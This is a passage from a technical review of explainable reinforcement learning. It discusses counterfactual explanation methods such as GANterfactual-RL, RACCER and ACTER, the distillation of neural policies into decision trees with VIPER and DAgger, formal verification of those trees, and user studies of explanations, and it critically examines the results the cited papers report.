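- The discriminator should assign the new frame to the desired action a′.
- Translating the new frame back to the original action should restore the original frame, so that G(G(s, a′), a) ≈ s.

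The third aim discourages needless changes, which the generator would have to undo when converting the frame back. Training requires only recorded frames and the agent's action in each, so the method doesn't need access to the policy's internals. Huber and colleagues made the agent take random actions 20% of the time to reach more varied states, but excluded those actions from the data. They also removed duplicate frames and balanced the number of examples per action. When they skipped this preparation for one agent, the validity of its counterfactuals fell from 59% to 45%.

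They compared their method with Olson's on three Ms. Pacman agents and on the two Space Invaders agents from the study of the hidden ship. In the table, validity is the share of counterfactual frames in which the agent chose a′. The last two columns give the share of pixel values that stayed the same.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged, Olson's method |
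|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, normal rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms. Pacman, power pills only | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms. Pacman, survival only | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

If the agents responded to the altered frames by choosing actions uniformly at random, validity would be 20% in Ms. Pacman, where they had five actions, and about 17% in Space Invaders, where they had six. Olson's method barely does better, yet its frames had allowed 27 of 30 people to find the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which is enough to expose an object that the agent can't see. The frames are therefore useful for finding such flaws but are poor evidence about a particular action, since most of them don't lead to the action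 they are supposed to explain.

The test may have caused some of the failures. The agents receive four frames at a time, but both methods generate only the most recent one. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of the generated frame, so the input showed no movement. A policy that depends on where a ghost is heading could react differently to this input than it would to the same frame during play.

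*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) handles the stack of frames by computing a saliency map across the whole sequence. A generator then uses the map to concentrate its changes on the salient regions. This combines saliency maps with counterfactuals, but errors in the map can carry over to the counterfactual. If the map misses an object that the policy depends on, the generator will tend to leave that object unchanged.

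Huber and colleagues then tested whether counterfactuals help people understand an agent's strategy. Participants saw five states from each Ms. Pacman agent and selected the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of three points, those with Olson's counterfactuals averaged 1.18, and those with GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65, which was significantly higher than both other groups. But neither kind of counterfactual helped people decide which agent would score more points or survive longer. People with no counterfactuals were also significantly more satisfied than those with Olson's.

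The groups were not quite comparable. The researchers recruited 30 people for each and excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group but none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the group without them, so the 23 people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may simply have been more careful.

### Behind the locked door

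All of these methods measure closeness in pixels or in the network's internal numbers, not in the actions that separate two states. Gajcin and Dusparic object to this, using an example from chess. They asked a method designed for classifiers for a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. It produced a position that looks much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. They add that chance can prevent the desired outcome even when a path exists. For example, a rejected loan applicant may do everything the explanation recommends but find a year later that the bank has raised its threshold.

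An invented grid shows how the two kinds of distance can disagree:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | key | | | goal |
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 1 | | | agent | |

A wall separates column 3 from column 4, and the only opening is a locked door in row 1. Opening the door uses up the key, and the door locks again behind the agent. The policy receives three numbers: the agent's column, its row and whether it is carrying the key (1 or 0). Without the key, the agent goes left to column 1 and then up to the key. With the key, it returns to the door and goes through. In column 4, it goes up to the goal.

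The agent is now at (3, 1, 0), and the policy moves it left. Someone asks why it didn't move up. There are two obvious candidates for the counterfactual state:

| Counterfactual state | Total change in features | Actions needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), just behind the door | 1 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 0), against the left wall | 2 | 2 |

A search by features returns the square behind the door. To get there, the agent must take four steps to the key, four steps back and one through the door. The explanation "it would have moved up if it had been one square further right" is true of the policy, but it could lead a reader to think that the agent should have stepped right. A search by actions returns the square by the left wall, and the explanation becomes "it will move up in two moves", which at least points towards the key.

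Whether a counterfactual has to be reachable depends on why the person is asking. A loan applicant wants a different decision, so an impossible change is useless to them. Someone who wants to know what the policy responds to may learn more from a state that the agent can't quickly reach. If the agent at (3, 1) were suddenly carrying the key, it would move right instead of left. This shows that the choice between left and right depends on whether the agent has the key, even though the agent would need eight actions to reach that state. Unreachability is therefore a stronger objection to counterfactuals used as advice than to those used to examine a policy.

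### Distance in actions and chance

*RACCER* puts the objection into practice. It searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to one where the policy chooses a′, and minimises

L = αR + βC + γ(1 − S)

R is the number of actions in the sequence. C is its cost, which the paper measures by the total reward along the way, so β must be negative for the search to prefer low-cost sequences. S is the certainty, the probability that the policy will choose a′ after the sequence. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the three.

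In the grid, suppose the floor is slippery and each step left fails with probability 0.2. After two steps left, the agent has reached column 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A third step raises this to 0.896, because the agent can fail once and still get there, and the wall stops it from going too far. If the weight on cost is 0 and the other two weights are 1, the shorter sequence has a loss of 2 + 0.36 = 2.36 and the longer one 3 + 0.104 = 3.104, so the search selects the shorter. The longer sequence has the lower loss only if γ is at least about 4.

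The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, expands the most promising nodes, and keeps only the states where the policy chooses a′. It therefore needs a simulator. A later version of the paper replaces cost with a measure of how likely the policy itself would be to follow the path, and compares the method with GANterfactual-RL in two small worlds. In the first, an agent must shoot a dragon while trees and walls that can grow back block its way. The second is Frozen Lake, a grid with icy patches where a move may fail.

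| | Gridworld, GANterfactual-RL | Gridworld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Policy chose a′ | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Realistic state | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of RACCER's advantages follow from its design, since it uses only simulator states in which the policy chooses a′. The comparison of distances is more informative. The researchers looked for each GANterfactual-RL state in a tree of up to 20 actions and gave it the worst score, 1, if it wasn't there. The averages were 0.98 and 1.0, so the tree contained almost none of these states. However, GANterfactual-RL was designed for images and may not have suited these small worlds.

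The cases where RACCER finds no counterfactual are also informative. In the gridworld, this happened in 123 of 500 cases, and in 80 of these the agent would never take the action in question. For example, an agent with the dragon to its right has no reason ever to go left. In Frozen Lake, the same was true of 72 of the 77 cases without a counterfactual, which leaves 5 real failures out of 400, or 1.25% (the paper gives 0.0125%). When an agent would never take the action, a generative network will still produce a picture, but the correct answer to "why not left?" is that the agent wouldn't go left in any state it could reach.

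The researchers repeated the test with agents trained for a tenth of the time. In Frozen Lake, the share of valid counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL fell from 46% to 20%. RACCER's counterfactuals were all still valid, but it found one in only 43.5% of the Frozen Lake cases, down from 80.75%. The paper nevertheless describes RACCER's performance as comparable to before.

In a user study, 121 people saw counterfactuals from one of the two methods and then predicted the agents' actions in new gridworld states. Those who saw RACCER's were right 76.19% of the time, significantly more often than the others, who were right 70.94% of the time. When they had to choose the cheaper or the faster of two agents, they were right 53.17% and 58.62% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show that either method is better than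 no explanation.

### Rewriting the past

RACCER works forward from the present, which suits a question about how to get a different action. Someone asking about a crash usually wants to know what should have happened earlier, so *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) takes the last k actions before a failure and searches for a different sequence that would have prevented it. The simulator replays the same random events, such as the movements of other cars, and the search accepts only sequences that avoid the failure in this replay.

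The search also selects for sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, alter recent actions rather than earlier ones, and still work when random events turn out differently. These aims can conflict. For example, changing one action may prevent this crash, but it might take three changes to prevent it in heavier traffic too. ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm that returns several sequences with different trade-offs, and the user chooses among them.

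Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on a simulated motorway, where a DQN agent had crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. ACTER found changes to some of the last five actions that would have avoided 89% of the crashes. Five simpler methods, each of which picks one notable moment and tries other actions there, avoided between 15% and 53%. ACTER's sequences would also have worked in 85% of the variations with different traffic, compared with 61% to 76% for the simpler methods.

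In a second task, where the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant, ACTER found a remedy for all 62 failures. The paper reports that ACTER's sequences were again the most robust to chance, but its table lists a score of 0.0 on that measure for every method that found any remedy, including ACTER. Taken literally, that score means the remedies would have saved the plant only in the weather that actually occurred.

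ACTER explains how someone could have prevented an outcome, but not why the policy acted as it did. For example, it may find that braking two steps earlier would have avoided a crash, but the policy might never brake in such a situation, and ACTER doesn't explain why.

In the user study, ACTER's full explanations gave people little or no advantage in diagnosing crashes. Sixty people saw ten crashes with explanations and then diagnosed nine more without them. Half had seen full explanations, while the other half had seen only which action to change, not what to do instead. The first group identified the right action 42.59% of the time and the second 42.22%. They found the right correction in 17.03% and 18.5% of cases, respectively. Yet the first group rated their explanations as significantly more useful and felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent, a false confidence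 that Gajcin and Dusparic call worrying.

### A bike-sharing system in 2026

Gajcin and colleagues have since put GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER into a software library called EARL, which they tested on the bike-sharing simulation described earlier. One version uses the original tree search, and another, RACCER-Advance, looks ahead with a faster evolutionary algorithm. The third, RACCER-Rewind, searches several steps back for other past actions that would have led to a different decision now. In the grid, its explanation for why the agent went left and not right could be that the agent had not fetched the key first.

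All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the selected states, but the task made this easy because any change in the action counted. An action in this system specifies which station to take bikes from, which station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. A state in which the policy moves six bikes instead of seven would therefore count, even though few operators would ask about that difference.

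The reachable states also differed in many features from the state being explained. The original tree search changed the fewest features, but that was still 31%, or about 12 of 38. RACCER-Advance changed 57% and RACCER-Rewind 59%. While the simulator runs from one state to another, customers rent bikes, return them and run into shortages, so a reachable state differs in much more than whatever changed the decision. The reader then has to work out which of a dozen or more differences mattered. GANterfactual-RL, which ignores the sequence of events, changed even more, at 69%.

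### Changing the policy instead of the state

All the methods so far keep the policy fixed. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that an explanation could also vary the agent's goals or its preferences between objectives. For example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi might want to know that the car would have taken the shorter route if it had not been going to pick up someone else. After a collision, a developer might want to know whether an agent that put safety ahead of speed would have slowed down. If the policy has no separate input for this preference, the developer needs a second policy to answer the question.

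In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) specify a desired return and search directly for the smallest change to the policy that achieves it. Comparing the original and changed policies shows what a weak agent would have to do differently to become a strong one, or which parts of an agent's behaviour would deteriorate first if it became worse.

The cart-pole example shows how changing the policy's weights differs from changing the state. At an angle of 0.02 and an angular velocity of −0.10, the policy's weights of 1 and 0.5 gave a score of −0.03, so it pushed left. The smallest weight change that raises the score to 0 makes the weights about 1.06 for the angle and 0.21 for the velocity, which is less than half the original velocity weight. A slightly larger change would have made the policy push right. But new weights also change what the policy does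 in other states. At an angle of −0.04 and a velocity of 0.10, the original policy pushes right and the altered one pushes left.

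## Copying a policy into a decision tree

Distillation replaces the neural network with a readable surrogate, usually a decision tree that tests features of the state and gives an action at each leaf. Many later methods build on VIPER, an algorithm Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their main goal was to prove facts about a controller, which is much easier when the controller is a tree than when it is a network.

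### States the original never visits

Fitting a tree to recordings of the policy, as in the pole example, is called behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only states that the original policy reaches. Suppose a network never lets the pole on the cart lean by more than 0.05 radians. The recordings then contain no example of how to recover from a lean of 0.08. If the tree makes a wrong push and the pole reaches that lean, the tree has to extrapolate, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further from the recorded states. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this drift breaks the usual assumption of supervised learning that training and test data come from the same distribution.

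DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011 to deal with this problem. As VIPER uses it, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree to them.
2. Run the tree in the environment and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the network which action it would have taken in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
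4. Fit a new tree to all the data collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

If the tree's mistakes tip the pole to 0.08 radians, the next round of data includes the action the network would take in that state. The method needs access to both the network and the environment, whereas cloning needs only recorded states and actions.

Adding states to the training data also changes what the tree describes. Li and colleagues object that some of the added states may never occur when the original policy is in control, yet they still affect the tree's structure. A tree of limited size then uses some of its branches to recover from its own mistakes. Those branches help the tree act well but do little to explain the original policy.

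### The cost of the worst mistake

Plain DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. VIPER gives each state a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible mistake there:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V and Q are the network's own estimates. Two invented states of the pole show the effect:

| State | Q(left) | Q(right) | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole almost upright | 95 | 94 | 95 | 1 |
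| Pole falling to the left | 80 | 5 | 80 | 75 |

Suppose the data contain 100 states like the first and 2 like the second. A tree that is wrong only about the falling pole agrees with the network in 98% of these states, but it drops the pole. VIPER draws a new training set in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The first group has a total weight of 100 × 1 = 100 and the second has 2 × 75 = 150, so on average 60% of the new set shows the falling pole, and a small tree must get that case right to agree with the network on most of the set.

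VIPER fits each tree with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time, and keeps the best tree after many rounds. If the network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities as Q-values.

The weight comes from a result by Bastani and colleagues, who prove that the expected return the tree loses relative to the network equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the tree visits, where a is the tree's action. VIPER uses the worst action in place of the tree's action, so it can compute the weights before it fits the tree. The weight is the exact loss from a mistake when there are two actions, but it can be too large when there are more. If three actions have Q-values of 60, 59 and 10, for example, the state gets a weight of 50 even if the tree picks the second action and loses only 1. Li and colleagues avoid this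 by using the loss from the action the tree actually takes.

Bastani and colleagues use an example to show that counting how often a policy agrees with the best policy can be a misleading measure of its quality. An agent starts in the middle of a row, with 99 states on each side. The best policy walks left for 98 steps and then turns down to collect a reward of 300. A reward of just under 300 lies at the far right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy on 99 of 100 moves but misses the turn and gets nothing, while one that always goes right agrees on only 1 move in 100 and earns almost the full reward.

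### Cart-pole and Pong

Bastani and colleagues evaluated VIPER on four tasks. The tree sizes below count both tests and leaves, so a tree with 3 nodes has one test.

| Task | Nodes | Network's return | Tree's return | Verified for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten timesteps |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The paddle never misses the ball (after a repair) |
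| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the input can shift, at five states, before the action changes |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | Nothing |

The first three trees earned the maximum return. The weighting also kept the trees small. Plain DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

For cart-pole, the researchers used Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, to prove that a pole starting close to upright would not tilt too far within ten timesteps. The proof took 1.5 seconds and relied on a linear approximation of the physics. A tree with a single test is enough for a perfect score because the task is easy, so the score does not show that the network relies on a single variable.

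Stability is a stronger property than keeping the pole up, because it requires the pole to settle upright. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Bastani and colleagues proved stability for another three-node tree, with linear formulas at its leaves, for states within 0.03 of the upright position. But they had trained that tree to copy a conventional controller, so the proof doesn't apply to any neural network, even indirectly.

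Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. Using Z3, the researchers found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss it. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the fault. With either fix, they then proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. The original network did not have this fault, although it may have other, undiscovered ones. So we can't assume that a proof about the tree, or a fault in it, applies to the network.

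For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead computed how much the input could change at five random states before the tree chose another action, which took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. They ran Reluplex on a separate network trained on the same features as the tree, because the original Pong network takes images as input.

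The original network received the whole screen as input, while the tree received only numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. If this network relied on the opponent's paddle, as some Pong agents do, explanations based on the tree would still attribute every move to the ball, and the tree's perfect score would not reveal the error.

### One action as a path of tests

The explanation of one action is the list of tests between the root and a leaf, with their answers. For the pole, a single test gave a fidelity of 87.5%, and a tree with five tests can reach 95.8%. At the usual moment, when the angle is 0.02 and the angular velocity is −0.10, its path is:

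1. Is the angular velocity above 0? No.
2. Is it above −0.133? Yes.
3. Is the angle above 0.033? No, so push left.

The action is correct, but the reasons are only approximate. At an angle of 0.04, the policy's score is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so it would still push left, whereas the tree's explanation implies that it would push right. The policy's action changes only above an angle of 0.05. The numbers 0.133 and 0.033 are corners of the staircase that the tree uses to approximate a slanted line, and they have no special meaning in the policy.

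How easily a reader can understand a path also depends on the features it tests. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trace a path for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. The vertical velocity is −0.58, below the thresholds of −0.05 and −0.1, and the craft is not rotating faster than 0.02, so the agent fires the main engine. Anyone can understand this as braking a fast descent. In Ms. Pacman, their tree tests some of the 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. On one path, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. When they had a language model put this path into words, it could only repeat that the features were above or below their thresholds.

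The printed trees stop after three tests to keep them readable, but the evaluated trees were full-sized. A reader who follows a printed path is therefore using a coarser model than the one whose fidelity the paper reports.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had more success turning paths into prose. Their agents search a building for victims and clear rubble, and their trees test understandable facts, such as whether a room is unexplored. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation from each path. When 29 people were asked to predict an agent's next move, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a plain text version of the same path. These ratios suggest that the plain path may have been worse than no explanation, although the researchers did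 not report that comparison.

The path also gives little information about what an agent will do after it achieves its current goal. When an agent that put clearing rubble first was about to do so, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly in 40% of cases with the path-based explanation, and in 65% with no information about the agent's behaviour. Each figure comes from only 20 cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that a path includes only the tests that bear on the current action. They used agents with hand-written strategies, so they could check the explanations against the agents' real goals. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a path reflects how a trained network reached its decision.

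### Ten disagreements in a thousand steps

A tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time will disagree with it roughly 10 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. If disagreements are independent, the chance of an episode with none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Both figures assume that the 99% holds in the states the tree reaches when it chooses the actions, but researchers often measure fidelity on states recorded while the network was acting.

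Li and colleagues quote a bound, due to Ross and Bagnell, on what such disagreements can cost. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the original with probability at most ε, averaged over the states that the *original* visits, then

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead the copy into states where nothing limits its errors, so every remaining step may add a cost of 1. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10,000. The total cost cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound does not rule out complete failure.

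DAgger has a better bound because it trains the copy on states that the copy visits. According to Bastani and colleagues, it is

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + uTε

plus a small remainder. Here ε is the training error on the collected states, and u is the most that a single mistake can cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, ten mistakes cost about 10. But if one mistake can forfeit all later reward, as when the pole falls, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. When the training error includes VIPER's weights, the factor u disappears from the formula. The extra cost then grows only linearly with T, as long as the copy is accurate in the states where mistakes are expensive.

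Both bounds require many rounds of training and a convex loss (one with no misleading local minima). Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees don't satisfy the second condition. The bounds therefore show why VIPER's approach is sensible, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular tree.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, give a worst-case bound that is uninformative in practice. They distilled the policies of simulated drones, which exchange messages while hunting for targets on a grid, into decision trees. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of states, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Their bound limits the networks' collision probability to that of the trees plus 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The 4.2 is the expected number of disagreements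 per episode, and the bound assumes that each one could cause a collision.

They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with those computed from the trees. The collision rate was 0.2% for the networks and 0.3% for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements happened close to another drone, which helps explain why they had so little effect on safety. They had more effect on the mission, where the networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 43.8% for the trees.

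### Faithful copies that play badly

Several recent results show that a surrogate can have high fidelity and a low return, or the reverse. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, which uses Shapley values to look for states on the border between two actions and fits a simple model to them. In the extended version, the network supplies the action for each border state. The first two rows of the table come from this study. The other two come from ReShap, which fits surrogates to every state recorded in 1,000 episodes instead of only to border states. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

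| Original policy | Surrogate | Fidelity | Return compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Road Runner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

A surrogate can lose most of the return through a few mistakes at critical moments, as in the example of the agent that misses its turn. Low fidelity can be harmless if actions are interchangeable, as several of Road Runner's 18 actions may be in a given state. The Lunar Lander agent evidently performed poorly, since a surrogate that disagreed with it in 27% of states earned almost twice its return. Although that surrogate performs better, it cannot explain why the original agent landed badly.

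The training data probably contributed too. Qian and Zhao used one border state for each pair of actions, which gave them just 36 examples for Ms. Pacman and 153 for Road Runner. ReShap uses far more data, but all of it comes from the original policy's play. This is behaviour cloning, so the surrogates never learn from the states that their own mistakes lead to.

Their linear regression models failed for a simpler reason. These models output a single number, which the researchers round to the nearest action. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so an output midway between left and right fires the main engine. The linear regression model of the DQN agent had a return of −1,471% of the original's.

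Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure of a surrogate and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for a surrogate that will be deployed, but not for one meant to explain another policy. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise VIPER for this, arguing that its loss favours return over consistency with the original policy. In one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, they found that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time. Their method adds a penalty to the reward when the surrogate disagrees with the original.

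The criticism applies only when the tree is too small to match the network in every state, since a tree that always matches it also has zero loss under VIPER. A small tree has to disagree with the network in some states, and VIPER favours trees that disagree where the choice of action hardly affects the return. Users may ask about these very states, because an action is most puzzling when another would have done equally well.

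Average fidelity also matters less than it seems for explaining a single action, because anyone with access to both models can check whether they agree in that state. If they disagree, the tree's path does not explain the network's action. Agreement alone is not enough, as the path for the pole showed. A stricter check is to change the state slightly in several directions and see whether the tree and the network switch actions at the same points.

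A perfect fidelity score can also be uninformative. The A2C agent that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pacman took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf copies this policy with 100% fidelity, but the path to that leaf contains no tests, so it doesn't explain the action.

### Large trees and added features

At a maximum depth of 15, each of Farooq and Iqbal's trees has about 1,800 tests. A path contains at most 15 of them, so a person can read the explanation of a single action, but nobody could understand the whole tree. Limiting the depth to 10 lowers the fidelity from 97.9% to 91.2%. Raising it to 20 increases the fidelity to only 98.3%, and the tree grows to about 4,200 tests. Farooq and Iqbal treat the full tree as something for software to check. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

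The high fidelity depends on features that the researchers designed. With only the 14 numbers that a drone observes, the trees matched the networks in 78.2% of states. The 97.9% match required 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of other drones in communication range. The improvement is some evidence that the networks compute similar quantities, but a tree can also do well with a feature that merely correlates with what the network uses. A tree's explanations can only refer to the features that the researchers gave it. Showing that a network represents the distance to a target would take an experiment on the network itself, like the edit that made the CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws.

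One way to get a smaller tree is to cut down a large one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The method counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes, and runs the tree again. If the return drops too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, because a rarely used node may be crucial. It also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

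In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then recovered to 206.4 with 32. The standard deviations were between 91 and 164, so some of this movement may be chance. At every stage, the method checks the tree's return but not its agreement with the network, so the pruned tree may play well while describing the network less accurately. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they acknowledge that people might find a larger tree with clear features easier to understand than a smaller one.

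Tests that combine features can also make the tree smaller. The pole policy needs only one such test, whether the angle plus half the angular velocity is above 0. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees from tests of this kind for policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value. The method then merges neighbouring regions that one formula can cover, and uses DAgger to correct the tree in the states that it reaches.

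In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. ORCAID reduced the policy to two rules, each with a formula for the acceleration:

- In one region, acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4
- Everywhere else, acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

Here x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled. The two rules performed as well as the original network. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's surrogates generally matched or outperformed ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods, usually with fewer parameters. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a lower error per action did not always lead to a higher return, because small deviations add up over an episode.

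Slanted splits may be harder to read than their small number of parameters suggests. "Angle plus half the velocity" is easy to picture, but the state in the half-cheetah task has 17 numbers, and a weighted sum of many of them is hard to picture. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models score the surrogates on 15 questions, and their scores favored ORCAID over ordinary trees every time in seven of the nine tasks and half the time in the other two. They did not test readability on people.

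There is better evidence that the rules help find weaknesses in the network. The researchers mirrored some of the rules, so that a rule for one side of the state space applied to the other, and let the mirrored rules override the network there. In a simulated swimming task, this improved the network's return in 61% of attempts, by up to 4.2%. This finding doesn't depend on how closely the rules match the network, because the researchers measured the improvement directly.

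To test readability, Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a tree for Ms. Pacman and four lists of feature values, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy, response times and ratings of trust. The study seems to have used the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper rather than ReShap's own. The feature values, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12, fit the earlier tree, which tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds in the thousands. ReShap's tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. With either tree, the study tested readability only in a narrow sense, because participants just had to compare numbers and could have answered every question correctly without learning anything about ghosts, pellets or the network.

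Instead of a single large tree, researchers have fitted a separate additive model to each phase of a robot's stride. They have also extracted finite-state machines from policies with memory, which a tree cannot copy if its only input is the current observation. Later sections describe both methods.

### Running the tree instead of the network

Doubts about the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matter if the tree itself controls the system, because the path of tests is then the computation that produced the action. Proofs about the tree apply to the controller in use, and engineers can repair a fault by editing a branch, as Bastani and colleagues did in toy Pong. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest continuing to train the rules in the environment, so that the network is only a starting point.

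The cost of doing this depends on the task. The table compares some of the returns that Ringer and Tokic measured before pruning:

| Task | Network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

There is little reason to keep the network for the first three tasks, but for the two robots the trees lose about half of the return. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree scored within about 4% of their network, but it had 9,757 nodes, and their network scored less than half as much as the one used here.

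When a policy works from images, something has to extract the tree's inputs from them, such as the ball's position in Pong. If a neural network does this, the reader can follow only the step from those inputs to the action. The numbered features in Ms. Pacman have the same problem.

Flying the drones with the trees instead of the networks might be worthwhile. Farooq and Iqbal verified the trees but meant the results to apply to the networks, so they needed simulations to connect the two. If the drones used the trees, the results would apply directly, but the chance of capturing every target would fall by 4.4 percentage points. This would still not prove that the drones are safe, because the calculation relies on estimates of how the other drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points and state that the total collision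 probability stays well below their limit of 1%. However, adding that error to the calculated probability of 0.41% gives about 2.1%, which is above the limit.

Even when the tree is in control, a path through it explains only one timestep. The paths for the toy Pong paddle's moves don't show that the paddle oscillates, just as the explanations of the pole didn't show that the cart shook. Z3 found the oscillation by combining the tree with the ball's equations and following both for up to 40 timesteps.

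## What people learn from saliency maps and from clips of behaviour

A few seconds of video can show several actions and their results, unlike a path through a decision tree or a saliency map of one frame. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether well-chosen clips, saliency maps or both help people understand an agent. Participants had to describe each agent's strategy and choose an agent to play on their behalf. Other user studies set narrower tasks, such as recognising an agent that reads hint pixels, solving chess puzzles or finding the agent that can't see its own ship.

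### Which moments to show

Much of an agent's play is uneventful, so a random clip may show nothing but Pac-Man in an empty corridor. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the best action, this score equals VIPER's weight, so HIGHLIGHTS would show the falling pole rather than the nearly upright one. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring states and adds the steps before and after each one to make a clip.

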